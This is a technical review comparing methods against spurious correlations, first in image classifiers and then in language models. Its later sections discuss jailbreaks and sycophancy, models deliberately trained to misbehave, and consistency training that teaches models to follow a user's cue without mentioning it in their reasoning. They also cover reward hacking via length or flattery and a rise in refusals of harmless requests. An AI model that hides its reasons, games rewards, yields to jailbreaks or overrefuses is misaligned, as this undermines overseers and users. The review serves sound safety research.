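| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 |

SITAR and JTT perform almost equally well. The Waterbirds test set has 642 images of waterbirds on land, so if that was the worst group, the 0.6-point difference is about four images. SITAR's scores are far higher than in the tests without counterexamples, but those tests used a different encoder, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the pretrained features.

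The training sets in this comparison contain shortcut-conflicting examples. Waterbirds has 240 of them, including both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. ERM can learn something from these images, and JTT depends on them. The comparison therefore does not test SITAR's main claimed advantage, that it works when such examples are missing.

Pal and colleagues also selected these models by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels. When Liu and colleagues selected JTT models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. SITAR might be less sensitive to the selection criterion, but results selected by worst-group accuracy cannot show this.

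Model selection may not need many group labels. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues reduced the labelled validation set to 119 images. But labelling even those images requires knowing what the shortcut is, and someone who knows that could also estimate its direction from labelled examples instead of guessing it from correlations.

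## Does partitioning fail when shortcuts are high-dimensional and entangled?

Pal and colleagues offer SITAR as an alternative to partitioning, which they consider brittle. One can set out their argument in four steps:

- Many shortcuts spread over many dimensions and overlap with core features. A lake can fill most of a photograph, and a hospital's stain affects every cell on a slide.
- Partitioning works only if the encoder puts the shortcut and the core features on separate axes.
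- If the encoder fails to do this, the core block either keeps part of the shortcut or loses part of the core features.
- A sensitivity penalty acts on the head, so it does not need this separation.

Yang and colleagues accept a version of this argument for their own method, Chroma-VAE. They say that the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which act as a shortcut, may hold too much information for the method to handle. The decoder has to reconstruct the whole image, so any background information that does not fit into z₁, the block meant for the shortcut, ends up in z₂, the block that the final classifier uses.

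Chroma-VAE can also lose core features when the shortcut is small. In the experiment with a blue patch on photographs of blond people, Yang and colleagues tested the classifiers with the patch moved to people who were not blond. An ordinary classifier scored 4.5%, Chroma-VAE 87.2%, and a reference classifier invariant to the patch 92.1%. Chroma-VAE's 4.9-point shortfall from the reference was small compared with its 82.7-point gain over the ordinary classifier. Yang and colleagues concluded that z₁ had absorbed some useful features along with the patch.

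### Waterbirds and Camelyon17 from pixels

The main evidence for brittleness comes from two tests in which Pal and colleagues trained on images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. The Waterbirds training set had no examples in which the shortcut conflicted with the label. All figures are percentages, with the standard deviation across training runs.

| Method | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | Camelyon17: training hospitals | Camelyon17: new hospitals |
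|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.8 ± 0.9 | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 95.6 ± 0.1 | 81.6 ± 0.6 |
| JTT | 62.3 ± 9.3 | 18.8 ± 6.6 | 94.7 ± 0.7 | 81.8 ± 2.5 |
| Chroma-VAE | 70.5 ± 0.8 | 11.2 ± 2.7 | 82.6 ± 1.4 | 74.5 ± 0.7 |
| SITAR | 57.1 ± 0.3 | 31.0 ± 1.8 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 83.3 ± 2.1 |

Chroma-VAE did worse than ERM on the worst group in Waterbirds and on the new hospitals in Camelyon17, and SITAR did best on both. However, SITAR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 31%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Chroma-VAE had the highest average accuracy on Waterbirds, 13 points above SITAR's.

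If the reported average weights all test images equally, Chroma-VAE probably failed mainly because it lost information about the bird, rather than because information about the background leaked through. About 78% of the test images show landbirds, so a classifier that ignored the image and answered "landbird" at random 87% of the time would average 70.5%, with 13% on the worst group, which is close to Chroma-VAE's result. A classifier that used only the background would average 50%, because each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

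SITAR does no better than guessing either. Answering "landbird" at random 69% of the time would give the same 31% accuracy on the worst group and an average of 61%, four points above SITAR's. SITAR improved on ERM's worst-group accuracy by seven points, more than the variation between runs, but neither method learned to recognise the birds reliably.

Waterbirds may be too small for training an encoder from scratch. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on the standard version without pretraining. Its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and it reached only 53.9% after they fitted a new head to balanced data. They attribute this to the small training set of about 4,800 images. Low scores from training on pixels could have the same cause, so they are weak evidence about high-dimensional shortcuts.

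On Camelyon17, SITAR's lead of 1.6 points over ERM is within the reported spread, and accuracy on this dataset varies a lot between runs. Chroma-VAE's deficit is too large to be explained by that variation. It was 13 points behind ERM on the training hospitals and only 7 points behind on the new ones, which again suggests that it lost core features. Knowing the hospital alone does not help predict the label in this dataset, so the predictive feature that z₁ could encode in the fewest bits may have been the tumour itself. In that case, Chroma-VAE failed because there was no strong shortcut to isolate, not because the shortcut had too many dimensions.

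### SITAR fails at low beta

The claim that a sensitivity penalty needs no separation conflicts with one of Pal and colleagues' own experiments. They trained SITAR on ColorMNIST with the noise strength α fixed at 1 and varied β, which controls how strongly the VAE's training favours separate axes. Accuracy on the shifted test was about 10% at small values of β, the same as for ERM, and rose towards the ceiling of 75% from β = 1 upwards.

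They explain that a low β leaves the colour spread over many axes, so no single axis correlates strongly with the label and the noise has no clear target. They say SITAR requires disentanglement, and attribute its low score on Waterbirds to imperfect disentanglement. SITAR therefore depends on much the same separation as partitioning does.

The failure at low β may have another cause. In the revised version of SITAR, the encoder, decoder and head train together, and the noise on an axis has a standard deviation of at most α, however widely the axis varies. If the KL term is weak, the network can therefore avoid the penalty by enlarging the colour coordinate and shrinking the head's weight on it. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from entanglement.

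On the same benchmark, β had the opposite effect on Chroma-VAE, which did about equally well at β = 0.5 and β = 1 and got worse as β rose further. It may work well at a low β because the classification loss on z₁ gathers the colour in one place without needing the KL term, and a nearest-neighbour classifier on z₂ is unaffected by small remnants.

The two sets of β values may not be comparable, though. The effect of β depends on the size of the reconstruction error, which the two papers define differently. Yang and colleagues use a decoder that also predicts a variance for each pixel, while Pal and colleagues use the squared error. Averaging the error instead of summing it also changes the balance between the reconstruction and KL terms. For a 64 × 64 colour image, which has 12,288 values, this shifts the balance as much as multiplying β by 12,288.

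### A nuisance factor that affects every axis

A small example shows what shared axes rule out and what they do not. Suppose a change k in the core feature moves the representation along (1, 0), and a change s in the nuisance factor moves it along (0.6, 0.8). Then

z = k(1, 0) + s(0.6, 0.8) = (k + 0.6s, 0.8s).

Both axes contain the nuisance factor. Keeping only z₁ leaves the nuisance factor with 60% as much influence as the core feature, and keeping only z₂ loses the core feature completely. Splitting along these axes therefore fails, as expected from the brittleness argument.

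But a linear head with the weights (0.8, −0.6) computes

0.8(k + 0.6s) − 0.6(0.8s) = 0.8k.

It ignores the nuisance factor and keeps 0.8 of the core sensitivity that a head of the same size could have had without any nuisance. Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) has the same effect. It turns the core direction (1, 0) into

(1, 0) − 0.6(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48),

which has a length of 0.8 and points along (0.8, −0.6). Editing the representation and desensitising the head thus cost exactly the same amount of core signal.

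Partitioning works too if we rotate the axes first. With (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) as the new axes, the nuisance affects only the first coordinate, and the second equals 0.8k. An encoder can learn such a rotation if its training favors it. This may be why Müller and Berens could split off the patient's sex in chest X-rays when they had labels for it, although sex affects much of the image.

SITAR cannot express the solution on the original axes, because it adds independent noise to each one. In a linear model, noise along the nuisance direction would give a penalty proportional to

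(0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂)² = 0.36w₁² + 0.96w₁w₂ + 0.64w₂²,

which is zero for the weights (0.8, −0.6). Independent noise leaves out the middle term, so it penalises (0.8, −0.6) exactly as much as (0.8, 0.6). Yet the second pair of weights responds to the nuisance almost as strongly as possible, with a sensitivity of 0.96.

The problem is worst when the training set has no shortcut-conflicting examples. If k and s both equal the label, coded as ±1, every training image lies at (1.6, 0.8) or (−1.6, −0.8). Both axes then have a correlation of 1 with the label and receive the same amount of noise. In the linear model with squared loss, the trained weights are proportional to (1.6, 0.8). A conflicting example with k = 1 and s = −1 lies at (0.4, −0.8), and its score is proportional to 1.6 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0 at any noise strength, so the model cannot classify it. A strong penalty along (0.6, 0.8) would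 give this example the correct positive score.

Applying that penalty requires knowing the direction, which can be estimated reliably from images within one class that are labelled for the nuisance factor, if there are enough of them. Correlation with the label doesn't identify the direction here because it points along (1.6, 0.8), a mixture of core and nuisance.

(In practice SITAR's encoder can rotate its axes during training, because it receives gradients from the noisy classification loss. If it did so, the encoder would be doing part of the separation that the head is supposed to make unnecessary.)

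### A shortcut that fills most of the latent space

High dimensionality is a different problem from shared axes. Suppose the latent space has 512 dimensions and the nuisance factor varies independently along 480 of them. Projecting out those 480 dimensions leaves 32. If the core feature points in a random direction, it keeps on average 32/512, or 1/16, of its squared length, which is about a quarter of its length.

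A head whose derivative is zero along all 480 directions can respond only to the same 32, so it loses just as much of the core signal. Multiplying its weights by 4 would restore the signal's size but also multiply the noise. Suppose two classes are four standard deviations apart along the core direction, with equal noise in every direction. A linear classifier then gets 97.7% right. With a quarter of that distance left, it gets 69.1% right, whichever way we imposed the invariance.

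A soft penalty can keep more of the core signal, but only by keeping some sensitivity to the nuisance. If the core direction lay entirely within the span of the 480 nuisance directions, no linear head could be sensitive to the core signal and insensitive to all the nuisance directions.

Real shortcuts may be less demanding than this example. A background covers many pixels, but if its parts change together, they may move the representation along only a few directions. Training can also place the core feature in a more favourable direction than a random one. For both strategies, the outcome depends on how many independent directions the shortcut occupies and how much of the core feature lies outside them. The brittleness argument identifies a weakness of methods that treat latent axes one at a time, but SITAR is one of these methods.

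### Retraining only the last layer

An encoder trained in the ordinary way may already be good enough if a suitable head can ignore the background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with their method, Deep Feature Reweighting. They trained a network by ERM, then replaced its last layer with a new linear layer fitted by logistic regression on a small dataset in which all groups were equally common. For Waterbirds, they used about 500 validation images. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

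The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent, for a ResNet-50. "Pretrained" means that the encoder had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

| Encoder | Original head | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained on the standard set | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| Pretrained, then trained without shortcut-conflicting images | 31.9 | 89.9 |
| Trained on the standard set only | 6.9 | 53.9 |
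| Pretrained only | – | 88.7 |

The encoder in the second row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and its original head failed on them. A new head, fitted to a balanced set with only 56 training images from the smallest group, reached almost 90%. The encoder had therefore learned what it needed to recognise the birds, and the head caused most of the failure.

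Pal and colleagues take SITAR's rise from 31.0% on pixels to 87.3% on pretrained features to confirm that pixel-space disentanglement was the bottleneck. But they also put the shortcut-conflicting images back into the training set. For ERM with a pretrained encoder, those images alone raised the result from 31.9% to 74.9%.

Deep Feature Reweighting also did better than SITAR on pretrained features, by almost six points on Waterbirds and seven on CelebA, where it reached 88.3%. Both methods used validation images with group labels. SITAR used them to choose between models, while Deep Feature Reweighting also trained on them. The new head lowered average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds.

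In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained without conflicting images got only 38.4% of the worst group right on ordinary test images, but 94% right on these. A network trained entirely on grey backgrounds did little better, at 95.5%. They also found that the class score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This is evidence against heavy overlap between the two, at least in a pretrained network on this dataset. But pasted birds may be easier to separate from their backgrounds than birds in natural photographs.

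A retrained head is still somewhat sensitive to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also fitted new heads to an encoder trained on ImageNet. Changing the background left the prediction the same in 87.5% of images when the head was fitted to ordinary photographs, and in 92.4% when it was fitted to images that combined objects and backgrounds at random.

The method also resembles partitioning in that the head, in effect, selects a block of coordinates to classify from. The ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 coordinates, far more than the number of balanced images, so Kirichenko and colleagues use an ℓ₁ penalty, which sets many of the head's weights to exactly zero. Without this penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7%.

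### What the encoder has to have learned

A new head cannot use a core feature that the encoder never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck, the core feature, in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label in 99% of training images, a head fitted to balanced data could recover the vehicle with high accuracy. When the digit predicted the label in every training image, the head did about as well as one fitted on a network trained only on the digits, which reached 61% accuracy.

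This was the hardest of the tests. When the core feature was a handwritten digit, a new head could recover it with 99% accuracy, even though the shortcut had perfectly predicted the label in training. So a perfect shortcut can stop an encoder from learning the core feature, but this is more likely when the core feature is much more complex than the shortcut.

Retraining only the last layer is similarly limited for texture. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, going by shape in only 21% of such cases. Retraining the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this share to 34%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%. Much of the preference for texture was therefore in the encoder.

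Retraining more layers can lower worst-group accuracy when balanced data are scarce. On Waterbirds, retraining all layers from scratch on the balanced validation images gave 35.6%, compared with 93.1% for retraining only the last layer.

### The new head needs balanced data

LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set. This suggested that the procedure itself made a network more robust. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that most of the gain came from better balance between groups.

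They varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the retraining. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were more balanced than the original training data. When its data were less balanced, worst-group accuracy fell. A head retrained at a given ratio scored about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio, most clearly on a dataset of online comments.

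Some methods improve the balance without group labels. Automatic Feature Reweighting, from 2023, gives each held-out image a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. If the network relies on backgrounds, the images with low p will include many waterbirds on land. Hill and colleagues attribute the method's success to this hidden rebalancing. It cannot happen if the held-out set contains no such images.

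It also helps to fit the head on images the encoder was not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced images from the encoder's training set, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7%, compared with 88.3% for validation images. The encoder represents minority images it was trained on differently from new ones, so if the head is fitted to training images, its inputs shift at test time.

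Results on realistic medical data are less encouraging. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that last-layer retraining can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Rescaling the features without group labels

A more recent approach only rescales the representation before fitting the head, because a penalty on large weights favours features that vary a lot. If the background coordinate has a standard deviation of 5 and the bird coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the background needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score, so its squared-weight penalty is 25 times smaller.

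*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by whitening the representation, so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitening is reversible if every direction has some variance, so it need not remove any information about the background. It helps by changing which features the head can use easily.

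Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without using group labels. It also helped on CelebA, but not significantly on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious feature. Adding it to Deep Feature Reweighting improved the result further only on Waterbirds. Holstege and colleagues point out that whitening relies on the assumption that spurious features are the ones with large variance, which may not be true of negation words. SITAR similarly relies on the assumption that spurious features are the ones most correlated with the label.

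Whitening also depends on shortcut-conflicting examples, though nobody has to label them as such. Holstege and colleagues derived the weights for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and more noise coordinates than training examples. Suppose the core feature matches the label up to noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of examples. After whitening, the core feature's influence on the score is about 0.97 and the spurious feature's is about 0.02, whatever the spurious feature's original scale. As the agreement approaches 100%, both values approach 0.5, so the head no longer favours the core feature.

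## Invariance of outputs and of activations in language models

In a language model, the spurious feature is often a few words of the prompt. If a user writes "I think the answer is B" above a multiple-choice question, many models become more likely to answer B, even when B is wrong. This tendency is called sycophancy. Jailbreaks exploit a similar weakness by surrounding a harmful request with other text, such as a role-play scenario, so that a model answers when it would normally refuse.

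In both cases, one can write the same prompt with and without the cue, which gives the matched pairs that are hard to obtain for photographs. One can then train the model to produce either the same output or the same internal activations for both prompts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches.

### The two losses

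Let p be the clean prompt and p′ the wrapped prompt, which contains the same request plus the cue. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on outputs. The original model first answers the clean prompt. Training then makes the model more likely to give that answer, y, to the wrapped prompt, by minimising

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | p′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) given the prompt and the answer so far. Nobody has to write a correct answer, because the model's own clean answer serves as the target.

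Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, works on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the network updates for each token. It minimises the average over layers l and tokens t of

‖h_{l,t}(p′) − h⁰_{l,t}(p)‖²,

where h⁰ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, since training on all positions made the model behave erratically. If the user's opinion comes before the question, ACT compares the activations on the question and ignores those on the opinion.

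Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether making the activations equal would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on wrapped prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting the activations at a single layer gave 65%.

### Results on sycophancy

The training questions came from three reasoning and science datasets, and the test questions came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested. The second is its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions.

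| Model | Original | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

On the four Gemma models, both methods improved resistance by about 10 to 15 points, and neither was consistently better. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable model in the study, BCT improved resistance by three points. ACT improved it by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

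The source of the target answers also mattered. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

### Results on harmful requests

For jailbreaks, the training data consisted of requests that the model refused when clean but answered when wrapped. BCT was much more effective than ACT here. On one test set, BCT reduced the jailbreak success rate on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT reduced it only to 52.2%. The gap was smaller on Gemma 2 27B, where BCT reduced the rate from 71.3% to 3.5% and ACT reduced it to 13.5%.

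BCT also made Gemini refuse harmless requests more often. On harmless prompts that look harmful, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% after BCT and to 95.2% after ACT. Developers normally add examples of harmless requests to the training data to prevent this, but Irpan and colleagues did not. Some BCT settings caused a smaller increase in refusals but also gave less protection.

Using both losses gave almost the same results as BCT alone. This may be because ACT needs a very small weight, 0.0001 compared with 1 for BCT, so BCT's gradients could have outweighed ACT's.

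### Why equal activations did not give equal outputs

Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. BCT made the outputs on the two prompts more alike but increased the distance between the activations, so it produced function-level invariance without representation-level invariance.

More surprisingly, ACT brought the activations closer together but hardly reduced BCT's loss, although an invariant representation should make every head invariant. This is probably because ACT does not make the whole representation invariant. When a language model writes its answer, each new token can depend on the activations of every earlier token, including those of the user's opinion, which ACT does not compare. Even the activations that ACT does compare become only similar, not equal.

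For both methods, Irpan and colleagues updated the attention blocks throughout the network rather than training only a head. These blocks move information between tokens. BCT therefore constrains the function but can also change the representation.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how training shifted the activations of Gemma 3 4B on 300 sycophancy prompts. ACT and two related methods shifted them in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different direction. Blocking the shift at a middle layer removed almost all of the effect of every method, including BCT.

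### Where each target works

Of the two related methods, one matches the activations inside the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and the other matches the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. Gautam and colleagues tested both, along with BCT and ACT, on five open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters.

Both new methods did much better than BCT on sycophancy. On a measure of biased reasoning where the original model scores 1, matching attention weights gave 0.019 and matching feed-forward activations gave 0.19.

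ACT and matching attention weights did best against jailbreaks on average, which reverses the ranking Irpan and colleagues found. The results differ most clearly for Gemma 3 27B. Irpan and colleagues reduced the jailbreak success rate on one test set from 76.4% to 11.0% with BCT. Gautam and colleagues used the same set of harmful requests and measured 49% before BCT and 51% after. The studies used different training setups, so it is unclear which approach is better against jailbreaks.

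BCT has a clearer advantage when the problem develops in the model's own responses. When a user repeatedly rejects their answers, Gemma models write in an increasingly distressed tone. On a set of puzzles, BCT reduced Gemma 3 27B's average frustration score from 4.50 to 0.54 on a 0-to-10 scale. All three activation methods made highly distressed responses more common.

Only BCT worked against attacks that insert text at the start of the model's reply. The activation losses were close to trivial in this case, probably because a language model processes text from left to right. Text in the reply cannot change the activations on the prompt before it, so training has no difference to remove.

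But invariance to one cue can be harmful in other situations. After BCT against frustration, the jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

### When the clean answer is already wrong

Both losses train the model to copy its own behaviour on clean prompts, so they can reinforce an existing fault. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. On models trained to be sycophantic, BCT increased the sycophancy rate by an average of 10.0 points and ACT by an average of 18.8 points. By contrast, Irpan and colleagues had started from models that usually answered clean prompts well.

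Another of their tests is closer to the Waterbirds problem. They trained models to predict the sentiment of restaurant reviews from data in which mentions of "ambiance" were correlated with particular ratings, then reversed the correlation in the test data. BCT reduced the error rate by 13.2 points on average and improved 14 of 20 runs. ACT increased it by 9.5 points and improved only 6 of 20. These results favour training the output, but neither was statistically significant.

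Africa and Mani also tested 70-billion-parameter models, but only with other consistency methods, which train a model on answers that the model itself has selected or revised.

### Following a cue without mentioning it

BCT trains the model to reproduce the whole clean response, not just its final answer. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning sometimes mentions the user's opinion, which can help a reader notice its influence. The clean response never mentions an opinion, since the clean prompt contains none. BCT could therefore teach a model to stop mentioning the user's opinion while still following it.

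Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. They looked only at questions where adding a cue had switched the model's answer to the one the cue favoured. After BCT, the models mentioned the cue much less often on these questions.

Their alternative matches only how often the model chooses the suggested answer. For each question, the model writes 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped one. Let q be the share of clean responses that choose the suggested answer and q′ the share of wrapped ones. Let T be 1 if a given wrapped response chooses that answer and 0 if not. Reinforcement learning then rewards the response with

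−(q′ − q)(T − q′).

If q is 5% and q′ is 40%, a response that follows the cue receives a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and a response that does not follow it receives 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. The reward does not depend on what the reasoning mentions.

On kinds of cue that were not in the training data, this method reduced cue-following as much as BCT in Llama and more than BCT in GPT-OSS, without significantly reducing how often the models mentioned the cues. However, GPT-OSS mentioned the training cue less often. The method needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but generating 256 responses per question took more computation. Imran and colleagues expect ACT to hide cues as well, but they did not test this.

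### Equal scores from a reward model

Shortcuts can also enter through the reward model, a network that scores responses and whose scores are then used to train a language model. It learns from pairs of responses in which people marked the better one. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l with scores r_w and r_l, training minimises

−log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

If people tended to prefer longer or more flattering responses in these pairs, the reward model may score length or flattery instead of quality. The language model can then earn higher scores by writing longer or more flattering answers, which is a form of reward hacking.

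One remedy is to train the reward model to give equal scores to responses that differ only in irrelevant ways. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) does this with a method called Crome, which pairs responses with an unrelated question. Both responses are then equally useless, so the reward model is trained to score them equally, however different their length or style. Crome also uses a language model to edit responses so that one aspect of their quality, such as factual accuracy, gets better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

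For a tied pair with a score difference Δ, the loss is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

It is smallest at Δ = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at Δ = 2. For small differences it is approximately 0.69 + Δ²/8, so it acts like a consistency loss on the scores. (The printed formula has the wrong sign on this term, which would reward unequal scores.)

Srivastava and colleagues tested reward models based on language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For a Gemma 2 9B reward model that compares two responses directly, accuracy on a standard benchmark was 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier data-augmentation method called RRM, and 87.8% with Crome. When they changed the inputs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text, accuracy fell by about 20% of its original value for Crome and 22% for RRM. Crome's scores were still far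 from invariant, and it was more accurate than RRM on the changed inputs mainly because it was more accurate to begin with.

Every version of Crome that used tied pairs beat the version without them. The version that did best on the changed inputs rewrote the rejected response to match the content of the preferred one, kept the rejected response's style, and treated the rewritten and preferred responses as tied. This is closer to a counterfactual edit of the irrelevant features than using unrelated questions is.

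### Constraining the reward model's representation

The alternative is to restrict what the reward model's representation contains. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced a method that compresses the representation before the head scores it. As *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) sets out, the network produces a random vector S for each response, and training minimises

−log σ(g(S_w) − g(S_l)) + β(KL_w + KL_l),

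where g is the head. The KL terms penalise information in S, as in a β-VAE, so S should keep only what helps predict which response people prefer. But a cue such as length does help predict this in the training data, and it takes little information to store. The loss therefore gives no clear reason to discard it.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, instead penalise dependence on a named cue, such as length. They group responses by the cue and penalise differences between the groups' distributions. They describe this as a penalty on the representation, but their final formula applies it to the score, which would not stop a new head trained on the same representation from using the cue. Their basic version also requires independence from the cue across all responses, which conflicts with accuracy if better responses really are longer. A second version applies the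 penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a third method, CausalRM, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. It splits the representation into a core block that the head uses and a nuisance block that the head ignores. A decoder must reconstruct the original representation from both blocks, which discourages the network from discarding information. Adversarial training discourages the nuisance block from carrying information about people's preferences.

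This last step has the same weakness as Jacobsen and colleagues' remedy for excessive invariance, because it pushes any cue that predicts preferences in the training data, such as flattery, into the core block. CausalRM counteracts this only by compressing the core block, a method it shares with InfoRM.

CausalRM nevertheless did well on a test with an artificial cue. The researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to preferred and rejected responses equally often. The table shows accuracy on this test and the change in points from a model trained and tested without the phrase. The last column shows how accurately a separate language model solved maths problems after training on each reward model's scores.

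| Reward model | Accuracy with artificial cue | Change | Maths accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2 | −11.4 | 67.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.8 | −4.0 | 48.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.6 | −1.7 | 74.0 |

Compression alone thus removed much of the cue's effect, despite the theoretical concern. But when a language model was trained on InfoRM's scores for maths, its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 48.0%, and predicted rewards and true accuracy moved far apart. A reward model can therefore resist one known cue and still have other weaknesses that a language model learns to exploit. InfoRM was a baseline in this study, so less careful tuning could also explain part of its poor result.

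These experiments used models with 7 billion parameters. They do not show whether constraining scores or representations works better, because the main comparisons for Crome and CausalRM use different data and benchmarks, and neither includes the other method.

### Entanglement in small language models

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, asks whether one can tell from a representation that a shortcut will do harm. He trained two models with about 1 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on three shortcuts:

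- In film reviews, negative examples were in capitals and positive ones in lower case.
- In the same reviews, "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" at the start revealed the sentiment.
- In sentence pairs, the number of shared words helped predict whether the first sentence implied the second.

At each layer, he trained one linear probe for the label and another for the shortcut. He measured entanglement as the absolute cosine between their weight vectors, |cos(w_label, w_shortcut)|, which is 0 when the vectors are perpendicular. He then added a penalty on overlap between the two directions in the last layer.

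The table shows accuracy without a helpful shortcut, after training on data where the shortcut was present or matched the label 99% of the time.

| Shortcut | Llama: ordinary | Llama: penalty | Gemma: ordinary | Gemma: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 69.6 | 79.6 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Speaker | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| Shared words | 80.2 | 90.2 | 81.3 | 91.3 |

The penalty helped with capitals and shared words but not with speaker labels, where the measured entanglement was already below 0.01. Probes could still recover the speaker label almost perfectly, so probe accuracy is a poor measure of how much the model relies on a shortcut.

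The results need replication before anyone relies on them. All four improvements are exactly 10.0 points, which is unlikely for separately trained models. The link between entanglement and harm is also weaker than it appears in the table. In a separate experiment with less training data, Llama's accuracy with and without the shortcut differed by about 30 points when the shortcut was the speaker label, but by only about 15 points when it was shared words. Yet Singh treats the speaker label as the less harmful case.
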